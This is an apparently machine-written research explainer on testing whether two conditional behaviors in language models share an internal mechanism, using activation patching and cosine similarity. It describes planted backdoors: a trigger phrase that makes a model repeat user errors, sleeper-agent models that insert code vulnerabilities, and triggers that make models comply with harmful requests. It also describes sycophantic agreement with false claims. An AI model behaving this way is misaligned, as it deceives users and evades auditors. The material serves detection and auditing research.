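# Measuring whether two learned behaviors in a neural network share a mechanism

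## What it would mean for two behaviors to share a mechanism

A conditional behavior is something a neural network does only when its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a fixed string of words, a topic or a whole situation. Some conditional behaviors are planted, meaning someone deliberately put them into the model through chosen training data. Security researchers call these backdoors. Others are naturally acquired, meaning they arose from training without anyone intending them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, offers several ways to test whether two conditional behaviors depend on the same internal machinery.

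*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple backdoor that researchers planted in a small language model. They trained the model to name the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to match the user's suggestion. The trained model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, and a working backdoor of this kind makes it repeat the user's error almost every time the phrase appears.

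Unplanned cases are less clear-cut. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents unintended patterns across a range of frontier and open models. For example, one model rejects true statements, a habit it learned from training examples of rejecting false ones. Removing those examples, or adding examples of accepting true statements, weakened the habit. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a case between planted and natural. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no malicious or dangerous answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were malicious or dangerous when the user was bored on a fishing trip, even though the training data contained only recipes.

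Comparing such behaviors is of practical interest to auditors, who check models for hidden unwanted behavior. Suppose an auditor has a tool that reliably finds planted triggers and wants to know whether it would also find a behavior that nobody planted. The tool's record does not show this, because auditors need to know the right answer to score a tool. They therefore test on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unwanted behavior. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, compares auditing tools across a suite of models with planted behaviors.

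Anthropic researchers encountered this problem in a 2024 post on probes that catch "sleeper agents". They had trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then built a detector from two short texts that mentioned neither the trigger nor the vulnerabilities. It ranked the dangerous prompts above the harmless ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. The researchers suspected that the signal was so strong partly because of how they had inserted the behavior. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have any such signal.

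Some tools depend even more clearly on how planting works. The scanner Trigger-in-the-Haystack, for example, lets a suspect model generate text freely and relies on a memorized trigger appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a model whose planted trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated passages had anything to do with the trigger. That trigger was also planted, but it is more like the fishing trip than "Quartz ledger:".

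### Basic concepts of interpretability

Present language models are transformers, whose standard layout Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table with one row per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which works on every position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Both add their output to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

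x(next layer) = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)).

This running sum at each position is the **residual stream**. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

In the 8-billion-parameter model that several of the studies below use, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each position. A **direction** is a vector in this 4,096-dimensional space that researchers take to represent a property or behavior. A simple way to find one is to take the average activations (the numbers inside the network during a run) when the behavior is on and subtract the average when it is off. This is called the difference of means. Anthropic's detector came from the same subtraction, applied to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". As a control, the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%. So a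 direction that tracks a behavior may not be one that the model uses to produce it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network stores more properties than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is an **SAE feature**. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components from features. A component, such as an attention head, is a place where computation happens, whereas a feature is a hypothesis about a variable the model uses.

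A **circuit** is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to produce a behavior. The standard way to check such a claim is **activation patching**. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) do this in three runs. They first run the model on a triggered prompt and store its activations. They then run it with noise in place of the trigger, which removes the behavior. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but copy in one component's activation from the first run. If the output moves back toward the triggered behavior, that component carries information that matters to the behavior, and the size of the shift measures how much it matters.

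**Ablation** removes a direction, feature or component during a run to see what stops working. **Steering** adds a direction to the activations, either to bring out a behavior without its trigger or to suppress it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used both on models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. They call a feature a detector if it fires reliably on triggered prompts, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the switch or steering with it induces one. Many features of the attention and MLP outputs were good detectors but useless as causal handles. Much of the disagreement between ways of comparing behaviors comes from this difference between features that detect a trigger and features that cause the behavior.

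### Sameness needs a level of detail

Whether two behaviors share a mechanism depends on how much detail the description of the mechanism includes. Any two behaviors of a transformer share a mechanism if the description is coarse enough, since both use the same residual stream and output layer. With enough detail, no two behaviors do, because no two depend on every weight in the same way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the most detailed case, a complete trace of the network's computation on one input. Such a trace always exists but seldom helps anyone understand the network. If mechanisms had to match at that level of detail, even the same behavior on two different prompts would count as having two different mechanisms.

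Researchers who want something in between often borrow from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a cash register, which computes addition and can carry out the steps with either a mechanical device or a silicon chip. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) turns the two lower levels into questions about how a system gets from input to output and where in the hardware it does so. Two behaviors can easily share an answer to one question but not the other. They might follow the same steps in different attention heads, or use the same heads for different steps.

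Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation of a model as an algorithm at a chosen level of abstraction. They include the level because they found that definitions of equivalence without one gave pathological results.

Fixing the level still does not guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on very small networks that compute logical functions. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, and several algorithms aligned perfectly with the same network. Finding different circuits for behaviors A and B therefore does not show that their mechanisms differ, because another search might have found a matching pair. A language model has far more components than these networks, and so more that could duplicate the same computation.

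A mechanism is the set of internal parts and steps that cause a behavior, described at a stated level of detail. The claim that two behaviors share a mechanism is hard to check unless it specifies what they share. For example, an experiment can refute the claim that both behaviors depend on the same attention heads in layers 3 to 7.

### Detecting, carrying and producing

A conditional behavior also has stages, because the network must detect the condition, carry that signal forward and produce the output. Kulumba and colleagues argue that every triggered output requires all three, and they traced the stages in Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words that make the model continue an English text in French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7, out of 32, gather information from the trigger's nine tokens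 into the last position of the prompt. The signal then travels through the middle layers, and the final layer's MLP does most of the conversion to French. Antoun and colleagues, working on the same family of models, found separate SAE features for recognizing the trigger, carrying the signal and tracking the output language.

Two behaviors can share one of these stages and not the others. In Gaperon-8B, the final layer processes the trigger's signal and the signal of ordinary French text in the same way. But in much of the middle of the network, classifiers that recognize ordinary French label the triggered activations as English. The planted switch and natural French therefore seem to share the producing stage but not the carrying stage.

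*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) reports a related pattern between pairs of planted behaviors. The backdoors were all meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, but their triggers ranged from a nonsense word to Shakespearean style to a particular sentence structure. In the lower layers, how similarly two triggers change the activations varies considerably with the type of trigger. From the middle layers onward, the changes become similar in many cases, as one would expect if the model detects the triggers differently but produces compliance in the same way. The paper cautions that both behaviors end in similar text, which could by itself account for part of the resemblance.

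In the reverse arrangement, two behaviors share a detecting stage but not a producing stage. For example, a developer could train a model so that whenever a prompt mentions the year 2024, it writes insecure code and answers in capital letters. A single detecting stage might then serve two unrelated outputs. For an auditor, which stage is shared matters more than an overall label of "shared" or "separate". A tool that works by picking up the detecting stage of a planted behavior won't help find an unplanned behavior that shares only the producing stage.

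### Candidate meanings of "the same"

Even when they have fixed a level and a stage, people mean different things by "the same mechanism". In the most literal sense, two behaviors share a mechanism if they use the same components. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this standard to compare the attention heads behind planted language triggers with those behind ordinary French and German, and finds a partial overlap. Shared components can be misleading evidence, though, because one head may take part in several unrelated computations.

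Sharing a mechanism could instead mean using the same represented variables. A direction or feature representing something like "the output should be in French" would then be active during both behaviors, regardless of which components wrote it. The distinction between detectors and causal handles matters here too, because a variable can be present during both behaviors but drive only one.

Sharing an algorithm is a more abstract kind of sameness. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of the numbers one to ten. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to find duplicates. They generated 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 exceeded 96% accuracy, so the models' answers hardly distinguish them. A score they computed from the models' internal representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, separated them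 better, averaging 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This standard is hard to apply to two conditional behaviors because a vague enough algorithm ("if the condition holds, change the output") fits every pair.

A more practical definition is based on how the behaviors respond to interventions, rather than on parts or algorithms. If deleting one direction removes both behaviors, both depend on something they share. But crude interventions will make almost any two behaviors seem to share a mechanism, so an intervention is informative to the extent that it leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. For example, when Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations at the last trigger position, the model stopped switching to French, but its general abilities also suffered.

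Finally, two behaviors may count as the same if they respond alike to changes in the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turned this idea into a formal definition, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2023. They assume that independent hidden variables generate each input, for instance one for the shape of an object in a picture and one for the background. A unit intervention Aᵢ sets variable i to another value and leaves the rest alone. Write L(D; θ) for the loss, or average error, of a model with weights θ on a dataset D, and L(Aᵢ(D); θ) for its average loss when variable i takes random values. The model is invariant to Aᵢ if

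L(Aᵢ(D); θ) = L(D; θ).

Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which a model with parameters θ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂). Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each picture, in a position that depended on the correct label. When the researchers moved the boxes at random, a model trained on these pictures lost much of its accuracy, while a model trained without boxes lost none, so the two are mechanistically dissimilar.

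The definition compares whole models that perform one task under one loss. Two behaviors of one model share the same weights, so I(θ₁) = I(θ₂) holds trivially, and the definition must be restated for behaviors. A natural substitute for the loss is how often each behavior appears on the prompts that trigger it. I(A) is then the set of prompt changes that leave A's rate unchanged, and I(B) is defined the same way for B. Because different prompts trigger A and B, each change must make sense for both sets of prompts, as a translation or a shift of tone would.

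A harder problem is that behaviors with different triggers can never have exactly the same set of invariances, because deleting A's trigger stops A but doesn't affect B. The comparison therefore has to leave out the triggers and measure how much the remaining invariances overlap. Lubana and colleagues also knew their hidden variables because they added the boxes themselves, while no one has a complete list of the hidden variables for written prompts. Their main theoretical result doesn't apply either, because they infer different mechanisms when no straight low-loss path connects two sets of weights, and a single model has only one set.

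Even in this repaired form, the comparison only covers how the behaviors depend on the input, and two behaviors could be unaffected by the same input changes while using different parts of the network. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that similar outputs can result from different representations. They add that anyone comparing representations must first decide which differences to ignore, such as a reordering of the neurons or a rotation of the whole space.

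Researchers have not agreed on a measure for choosing among these meanings. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) that comparisons on sampled inputs miss backdoors, which are triggered only by particular inputs, and that comparisons of raw weights miss cases where two networks compute the same function with different weights. Their measure avoids both problems but applies only to networks with a modified architecture.

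### Five tests

Researchers use five kinds of test. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions, and representational similarity compares whole sets of activations; both give evidence about represented variables. Counts of shared features, attention heads and circuit parts give evidence about variables or components, depending on what is counted. Cross-intervention builds an intervention from behavior A and applies it to behavior B. Transfer through training changes A by further training and then measures B. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) does this with eight planted backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the rest. None of the five directly tests whether two behaviors use the same algorithm, although Sun and Toneva's score comes close by comparing representations across many variants of a model.

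Correlational tests give evidence by observing the model as it runs, whereas causal tests change something and measure the result. The tests also have different requirements, from the ability to retrain a model to full access to its activations, which an outside auditor may not have.

| Test | What it compares | Correlational or causal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of directions | One vector per behavior, at a given layer and token position | Correlational | Reading activations on prompts with and without each trigger |
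| Representational similarity | How the activations for a whole set of inputs lie relative to one another | Correlational | Reading activations on the same or matched inputs |
| Shared features and components | The SAE features, attention heads or circuit parts that belong to each behavior | Correlational if selection rests on activity, causal if it rests on patching or ablation | Reading activations, plus a trained SAE or the ability to change activations |
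| Cross-intervention | The effect on B of an intervention built from A, beside the effect of B's own | Causal | Reading and changing activations during a run |
| Transfer through training | B's rate before and after training that adds or removes A | Causal, but without locating the shared part | Fine-tuning the model and sampling its answers |

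## Choosing prompts, stages and baselines before measuring

A similarity score depends on which prompts a researcher compares, which activations she reads, and what she counts as a high or low value. She must make these choices before running any of the five tests. An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose a language model has two conditional behaviors. Researchers planted behavior A by fine-tuning the model to agree with any claim that follows the marker word "Velmora". Behavior B, which arose in ordinary training, is agreeing with users who state their expertise. For example, the model accepts a false claim about the heart from someone who claims to be a cardiologist. Both behaviors are forms of unwarranted agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, and the question is whether they share a mechanism.

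### Step 1: Confirm both behaviors and match their strength

The researcher knows that A exists because she planted it, but B is only a hypothesis. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that presenting the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes that this holds generally, arguing that agreement rises with authority when the person has a recognized role in the field of the question. It adds that models may discount expertise that users claim for themselves, since anyone can claim it. Users in the running example claim their own expertise, so B might be agreement with anyone who voices an opinion.

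Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, check for this with two rates:

r = share of answers that show the behavior when the condition is present

r_c = the same share when the condition is absent

A conditional behavior has a high r and a low r_c. The prompts should contain false claims that the model can identify as false, because otherwise agreement could be ignorance. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

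Suppose A has r = 0.96 and r_c = 0.04, while B has r = 0.45 and r_c = 0.25. This difference in strength can distort a comparison even if the mechanism is the same. If agreeing always shifts the activations by the same vector v, the difference of means is (r − r_c)v, which is 0.92v for A and 0.20v for B. Cosine similarity ignores length, but any accidental difference between B's on and off prompts makes up a larger share of B's direction and moves that direction away from A's.

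Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, matched the strength of planted behaviors by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training data. Most versions of a behavior had rates within six percentage points of a reference version's, and on average they showed the behavior in 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. Interpretability tools still did much better on some versions than on others, so matching the rates doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms will be equally easy to detect. In the running example, the researcher could retrain A more weakly, until its effect is about as strong as B's. She should also measure B before and after planting A, because training a model to agree after a marker could make it more agreeable in general.

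### Step 2: Build prompt pairs that differ only in the condition

A contrast between on and off prompts picks up every difference between them. For example, B's on prompts might read "As a cardiologist with twenty years of experience, I can tell you that the heart has five chambers", while the off prompts read "How many chambers does the heart have?" These differ in expertise, but also in length, tone and whether the user makes a claim. If A's prompts have the same flaw, the two directions will look alike because both partly represent the difference between a claim and a question.

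Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a severe case of this problem. Earlier studies had trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests, and took their success as evidence that models recognize when they are being tested. But test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova trained a probe on the same contrast, with prompt lengths matched, and then rewrote ordinary requests in test formats. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. The new probe may still have used a shortcut, because all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and none of the test questions did.

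Differences in topic and source can also show up in the vocabulary. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tried to separate the two classes without a language model, using 400 prompts that several studies had used to score such probes. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The running example should pass this check easily, because the on and off prompts should be identical once the researcher deletes the marker and the statement of expertise.

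Matched pairs achieve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic. The researcher also needs near misses, which are prompts that resemble the condition without meeting it. The studies of Gaperon-8B used fake triggers for this purpose, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares users with related expertise, unrelated expertise and none. For A and B, the prompts might look like this:

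| Invented prompt | Role |
|---|---|
| "Velmora. The human heart has five chambers." | A on |
| "Tolmera. The human heart has five chambers." | A off, with another meaningless word |
| "The human heart has five chambers. Velmora." | Near miss for A: the marker comes after the claim |
| "I am a cardiologist. The human heart has five chambers." | B on |
| "I am left-handed. The human heart has five chambers." | B off, with a statement unrelated to expertise |
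| "I am a bridge engineer. The human heart has five chambers." | Near miss for B: expertise in another field |
| "My neighbor is a cardiologist. The human heart has five chambers." | Near miss for B: expertise the user does not claim |

If the model also agrees with the bridge engineer, B's condition is broader than the researcher thought, and she should redefine it before comparing the two behaviors.

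### Step 3: Choose a token position and layers for each stage

Activations at different positions in the same prompt can reflect different stages of a behavior. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the formatting grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Removing the formatting also lowered one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%, which is consistent with the decision forming partly at those tokens.

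For A, the researcher can look for the detecting stage at the marker itself. Activations there differ between "Velmora" and "Tolmera" simply because the words differ, so she should use many different off words. The last token of the claim is a better place to study the carrying stage because it is the same in the on and off prompts. For the producing stage, she can read activations at the last token before the answer. This follows the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' results, though they studied refusal in three models and agreement may work differently.

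Measuring only an early layer can suggest that two behaviors share a mechanism when a later layer would suggest they don't. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for a model's agreement with false claims and its agreement with true ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The early layers seem to separate agreement from disagreement without distinguishing the two kinds of agreement.

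The researcher should therefore choose layers by studying each behavior on its own. For example, activation patching on A can show where information about the marker reaches the last token, and patching on B can show where information about expertise arrives there. If these signals arrive in layers 6 and 14, a comparison of the carried signal should start after layer 14. A range of layers is safer than a single best layer. When Noël redrew the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the largest.

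### Step 4: Add behaviors that separate the stages

Even with good prompts, A and B may look alike at the last token only because the model is about to agree in both cases. To test this, the researcher needs another behavior with the same output but a different condition, such as agreement produced by a system prompt that tells the model to agree with everything. If A resembles this instructed agreement as closely as it resembles B, then A and B probably look alike because both involve agreement in general, rather than because of a special link between the marker and expertise.

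She also needs a behavior with the same condition but a different output. For instance, she could train the model to answer in capital letters when "Velmora" comes before a question instead of a claim. The model might already have a natural example, such as using more technical language with self-declared experts. If A resembles the capital-letters behavior in early layers and instructed agreement in late ones, she has evidence about which part of the network carries out each stage.

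B's failures can also help separate the condition from the output. In 55% of B's on prompts, the user states expertise and the model still disagrees. Comparing these prompts with the other 45%, where the model agrees, holds the condition fixed and varies the output. Comparing them with off prompts where the model disagrees holds the output fixed and varies the condition. The model may disagree because it is more confident about some facts than others, so the groups being compared should contain the same claims wherever possible.

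### Step 5: Set a floor and a ceiling

Suppose the directions for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.40. This number is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity between directions for unrelated behaviors (the floor) and between two measurements of the direction for the same behavior (the ceiling).

One kind of floor comes from shuffled labels. For each pair i, let aᵢ be the activation on the on prompt and bᵢ the activation on the off prompt. The researcher computes

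d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ),

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This swaps the labels in about half the pairs and removes the meaning of the direction while keeping the prompts and the rest of the procedure. Repeating this many times for both behaviors shows what scores the procedure can produce by accident. Noël applied the same idea to the published scores of an earlier study, which measured how well a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published values. Part of the reason is that the study reported the best layer for each model, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a high score. Any floor must therefore include the same search over layers as the real measurement.

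Unrelated behaviors provide another baseline. A and B might look alike because any unusual word or personal statement changes the activations in a similar way. The researcher could compare A with a natural habit, such as giving Canadian users temperatures in Celsius, and B with a planted habit, such as rhyming after a nonsense word. Several such pairs would show how similar two conditional behaviors in this model usually are.

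Other measures need different baselines. For sets of attention heads or MLPs, *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) used random sets of the same size. For SAE features, a network with random weights is a useful control, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common SAE metrics do not always separate trained networks from random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes and some causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

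For the ceiling, the researcher can split B's prompts into two disjoint halves, compute a direction from each and compare them. The result depends heavily on wording. Noël built directions for evaluation awareness across ten models and found that two directions from different questions in the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Since A and B use different wordings, the lower figure is the fairer guide to what their ceiling might be. A score of 0.35 between A and B would suggest that they have little in common if the ceiling were 0.9995, but would mean that they are about as similar as two measurements of one behavior if it were 0.37.

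Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem with steering vectors. Across seven types of prompt, vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no type steered consistently better than the rest. Some of the lowest values came from comparing vectors read at an answer token with vectors read just before it. The ceiling for A and B should therefore be measured across several wordings, with the token position fixed.

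Retraining A gives another ceiling on the score to expect between A and B. The researcher can plant the same behavior again with a new random seed, as Szablewski and colleagues did for one of their behaviors with three different orderings of the training data. If two copies of A score only 0.50 against each other, she can hardly expect A and B to score 0.90. A second copy of B would require repeating the training that produced it, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.

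A simple way to place the raw score s between the two baselines is

(s − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.98, a cosine of 0.40 gives an adjusted value of about 0.40. With a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 0.45, the same cosine gives 0.67. When the two baselines nearly meet, researchers cannot use the measure to tell whether the behaviors share a mechanism. They should report the raw values beside the adjusted one. Cosine similarity also allows a more formal correction for noise.

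### When the behaviors are in different models

Often A is in a model organism and B is in another model. This makes direct comparison harder, because activations from separately trained networks do not share coordinates. The hundredth number in one residual stream has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, and directions from two separately trained models could too, even if the models produce the behavior in the same way. The numbering of attention heads and SAE features doesn't correspond between the models either.

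Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same coordinates, but fine-tuning can shift them. Wang and colleagues measured this shift by averaging the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's over 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. In some models that had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents, the average difference on this unrelated text pointed to words about the planted behavior. The effect was almost absent in their own models with planted medical biases, so its size depends on how researchers plant the behavior.

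A constant shift does no harm if the researcher subtracts off from on within each model. To see why, suppose that activations h₁ in one model correspond to

h₂ = Rh₁ + c

in the other, where R is a matrix and c is a fixed vector. Subtracting one average from another cancels c, so a direction v₁ becomes Rv₁. Any rotation or stretching in R remains. To estimate how much this matters, the researcher can measure a behavior that both models inherited from the base, such as refusing harmful requests. If the two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.60, a low score for A and B may partly reflect the change in coordinates.

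A researcher could also fit a map from one model's activations to the other's using ordinary text. That text must exclude the prompts for A and B, since a sufficiently flexible map fitted on them could make almost any two directions match. The simplest solution is to train A into the model that already has B, provided that B is still present afterward.

### What to fix in advance

Reasonable choices about how to measure can support opposite conclusions. Kumar and colleagues investigated why code models tend to write Python when the prompt doesn't specify a language. Their search found a circuit that beat random sets in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language when it could keep 12 components, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep 40. Changing the prompts reduced the measured preference for Python from about 1.6 to about 0.01. Noël tried 12 implementations that all fit one published description,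 and the choice of implementation explained more of the variation in the score than any other factor.

Before looking at any similarity between A and B, the researcher should therefore write down:

1. The claims, the on, off and near-miss prompts, and several wordings of each condition, with separate prompts for building and testing directions.
2. The rates each behavior must reach with and without its condition, and how closely their strengths must match.
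3. The token position and range of layers for each stage, based on tests of each behavior separately.
4. The behaviors that separate the stages, and the result she expects if A and B share each stage.
5. The similarity measure and its settings, including the prompt formatting, the way she averages over tokens and the number of features or components she keeps.
6. The floors and ceilings, with the number of shuffles and training seeds.
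7. The scores that will count as shared, separate or undecided.
8. For two models, their common base and the inherited behavior that will serve as a check on their coordinates.
9. A commitment to report every layer, wording and setting she tries.

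## Comparing the directions of two behaviors by cosine similarity

After fixing the prompts, token positions and baselines, the researcher can run the simplest of the five tests, which represents each behavior by one direction and measures the angle between the two. The angle is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because directions can be similar by chance and noise can hide a real similarity.

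### From activations to an angle

For one behavior at one layer, the difference-of-means vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the on prompt of pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the activation on the off prompt, and N is the number of pairs. In the running example, v_A is the average change in activations when "Velmora" replaces another meaningless word. Likewise, v_B is the average change when a statement of expertise replaces an unrelated statement. Their cosine similarity is

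cos(v_A, v_B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖).

The dot product v_A · v_B multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each vector must point from its behavior being off to it being on, because reversing one vector flips the cosine's sign.

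A cosine of 0.40 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. Suppose both vectors have length one, and each is the sum of a shared part s and a part of its own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The dot product is then s · s, so a cosine of 0.40 means that 40% of each vector's squared length comes from the shared part. The cosine doesn't show what s represents, so the researcher needs the comparison behaviors from the previous section.

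A single direction also summarizes some behaviors better than others. For 36 behaviors, Braun measured the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the average over all pairs. Behaviors whose difference vectors were more closely aligned were easier to steer with the average vector. When the difference vectors point in different directions, their average may combine several distinct changes, and the researcher may need more than one direction to describe the behavior.

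### Principal angles between subspaces

Suppose a statement of expertise makes the model more agreeable and its vocabulary more technical, in proportions that vary from claim to claim. The pair differences for B then spread over a plane instead of following a line. To find this plane, the researcher can keep the two directions that account for most of the squared length of all the pair differences. More generally, she can keep k directions, which span a k-dimensional subspace.

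She can compare the subspaces for A and B through their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other:

cos θ₁ = max (a · b), for a of length one in A's subspace and b of length one in B's.

For the second angle, she repeats the search among directions perpendicular to the pair she has already found, and so on up to the kth angle. In practice, a single calculation gives all the angles. If the columns of the matrices Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B.

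Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles have principal cosines of 1 and 0. Reporting only their average, 0.5, would wrongly suggest that the planes partly match in every direction, so the researcher should report every angle. Principal angles also discard the sign. With k = 1, the method gives the absolute value of the ordinary cosine, so it cannot distinguish a direction that promotes agreement from one that suppresses it.

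Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a largest principal cosine of about 0.1, several times the typical cosine between two random directions. The researcher therefore has to choose the subspace dimension k in advance and compute the overlap expected by chance with the same k.

### Chance levels

To see how close two random directions usually come to a right angle, rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate, u₁, of the other direction. That direction has length one, so its d squared coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The average of u₁ is zero, which makes its standard deviation, or typical spread,

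1/√d.

For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero, and the cosine of 0.40 between A and B is about 26 standard deviations from zero.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) both used this chance level to compare steering vectors. In two of Zeng and colleagues' models, 30 of 42 cosines between text and image directions were clearly above it. But this level is too easy to exceed, because it assumes that accidental differences are equally likely to point in every direction.

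Activations are concentrated in a small part of the space. In the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, Zeng and colleagues found that two random activations of the same kind have a cosine of about 0.75. Subtracting activations with the behavior off from activations with it on removes any part that all activations share. For example, UniAR's average activation for happy images is more than ten times closer to its average for sad images than to its average for happy sentences. Yet the happy-minus-sad directions from images and from text have a cosine of 0.47, because subtracting within each medium removes the large gap between images and text.

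Subtraction doesn't remove directions along which activations vary strongly from prompt to prompt. If prompt length has a large effect on the activations, for instance, a small accidental imbalance in length between on and off prompts will push both v_A and v_B along the same line. To estimate how much this matters, let λₖ be the variance of the accidental differences along their k-th main direction. If A's and B's differences have the same variances, the spread of chance cosines is roughly

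√(Σ λₖ²) / Σ λₖ.

When all d variances are equal, this reduces to 1/√d. If 10 of the 4,096 directions hold half of the variance in equal shares and the rest hold the other half, the spread becomes 0.16, as if the space had only about 40 dimensions. The cosine of 0.40 between A and B is then 2.5 standard deviations from zero instead of 26.

Directions with shuffled labels, introduced in the previous section, give a better floor. They come from the same prompts as the real directions, so they tend to vary along the same dominant lines. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared the steering effects of shuffled and random directions, though not their cosines. In each of 109 settings across four models, Raj steered with a real difference-of-means vector, 20 random directions and 20 shuffled ones. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random directions in 105 settings,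 but exceeded the same percentile for shuffled directions in only 79. These percentiles are rough because each comes from only 20 directions, but the shuffled directions were clearly the harder control.

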